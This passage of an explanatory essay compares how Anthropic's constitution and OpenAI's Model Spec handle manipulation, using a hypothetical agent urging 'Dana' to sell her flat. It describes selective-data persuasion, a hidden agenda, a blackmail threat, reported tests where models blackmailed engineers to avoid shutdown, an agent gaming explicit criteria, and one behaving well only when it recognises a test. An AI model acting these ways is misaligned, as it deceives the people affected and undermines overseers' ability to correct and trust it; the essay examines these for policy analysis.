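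This combines the idea of bypassing reason with the idea of tracking reasons and a disclosure test. But Askell and Carlsmith don't try to define "illegitimate" in simpler terms. They say that ethical terms in the document have their ordinary meanings, and they ask the model to draw on its understanding of human ethics. They leave the translation to a system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This should close many gaps that a narrow definition leaves open, provided the model understands the words and cares about following them.

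The 70% message clearly breaks these rules, because it creates a false impression through selective emphasis and its timing exploits a weakness. The 99% message is a well-reasoned argument, so it complies with the rule on manipulation. But if the reasons for selling and keeping the flat were evenly balanced, a separate principle about protecting people's autonomy would favour showing Dana both sides. The document also forbids hidden agendas, so an agent that concealed its interest in the flat would break the rules even if its argument were perfect.

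Taken literally, the rule on manipulation might permit the threat, since "sell or I will publish your messages" is an accurate appeal to her self-interest. The document's broader requirements to behave ethically and avoid harm have to rule it out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes made such threats, blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

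Two other features of the document limit the protection. Manipulation isn't among its hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do, although Askell and Carlsmith want honesty to work almost like one. And the honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, so Claude couldn't send Dana the selected data if it were writing to her on a buyer's behalf, but if the buyer asked for a draft to send under his own name, Claude would have to weigh the likely harm to her against the benefits of helping him.

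The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), committed the company not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. A year later, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

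This value concerns how an influence affects a person's abilities, and is closer to Rogers's hope for a client who directs herself than to any definition of manipulation. The selected data fails this standard because it leaves Dana worse at judging the market. The sound argument passes if her building is subsiding. But in early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also mentioned not steering users with an agenda. An agent that sends the argument only to get the flat has an agenda, so its message can support her agency and still come from the kind of agent OpenAI said it didn't want.

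Another of the five values is faithfulness to human intent, but here the intentions conflict. The buyer who deploys the agent wants the flat, while Dana wants to make up her own mind. In the 2025 version, developers' instructions took priority over users', within limits that OpenAI set. How well the new version protects Dana depends on where those limits fall in difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

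### Who checks whether an agent obeys?

Leaving moral words undefined makes a rule harder to evade but harder to enforce. Jenkins and colleagues argue that without explicit criteria for when an agent's behaviour becomes harmful, organisations can't measure compliance or attribute fault. When the developer both writes the rule and trains the model on it, outsiders have even less basis for judging either. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling a document of such rules a constitution can obscure who has the power to shape an AI system's behaviour and who is accountable for it.

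The agent can work around explicit criteria, though. If a regulator required at least five figures in every letter about prices, Dana's agent would find five that favoured selling. The regulator could instead keep the rule in ordinary words and check for violations with tests the rule doesn't list. The regulator might give the agent the same target in a good market and a bad one, tell it that an owner has asked it to stop writing, or let it discover a secret that would frighten the owner into selling. The agent might still behave well only when it recognised a test, so the regulator would also need to inspect letters sent to real owners.
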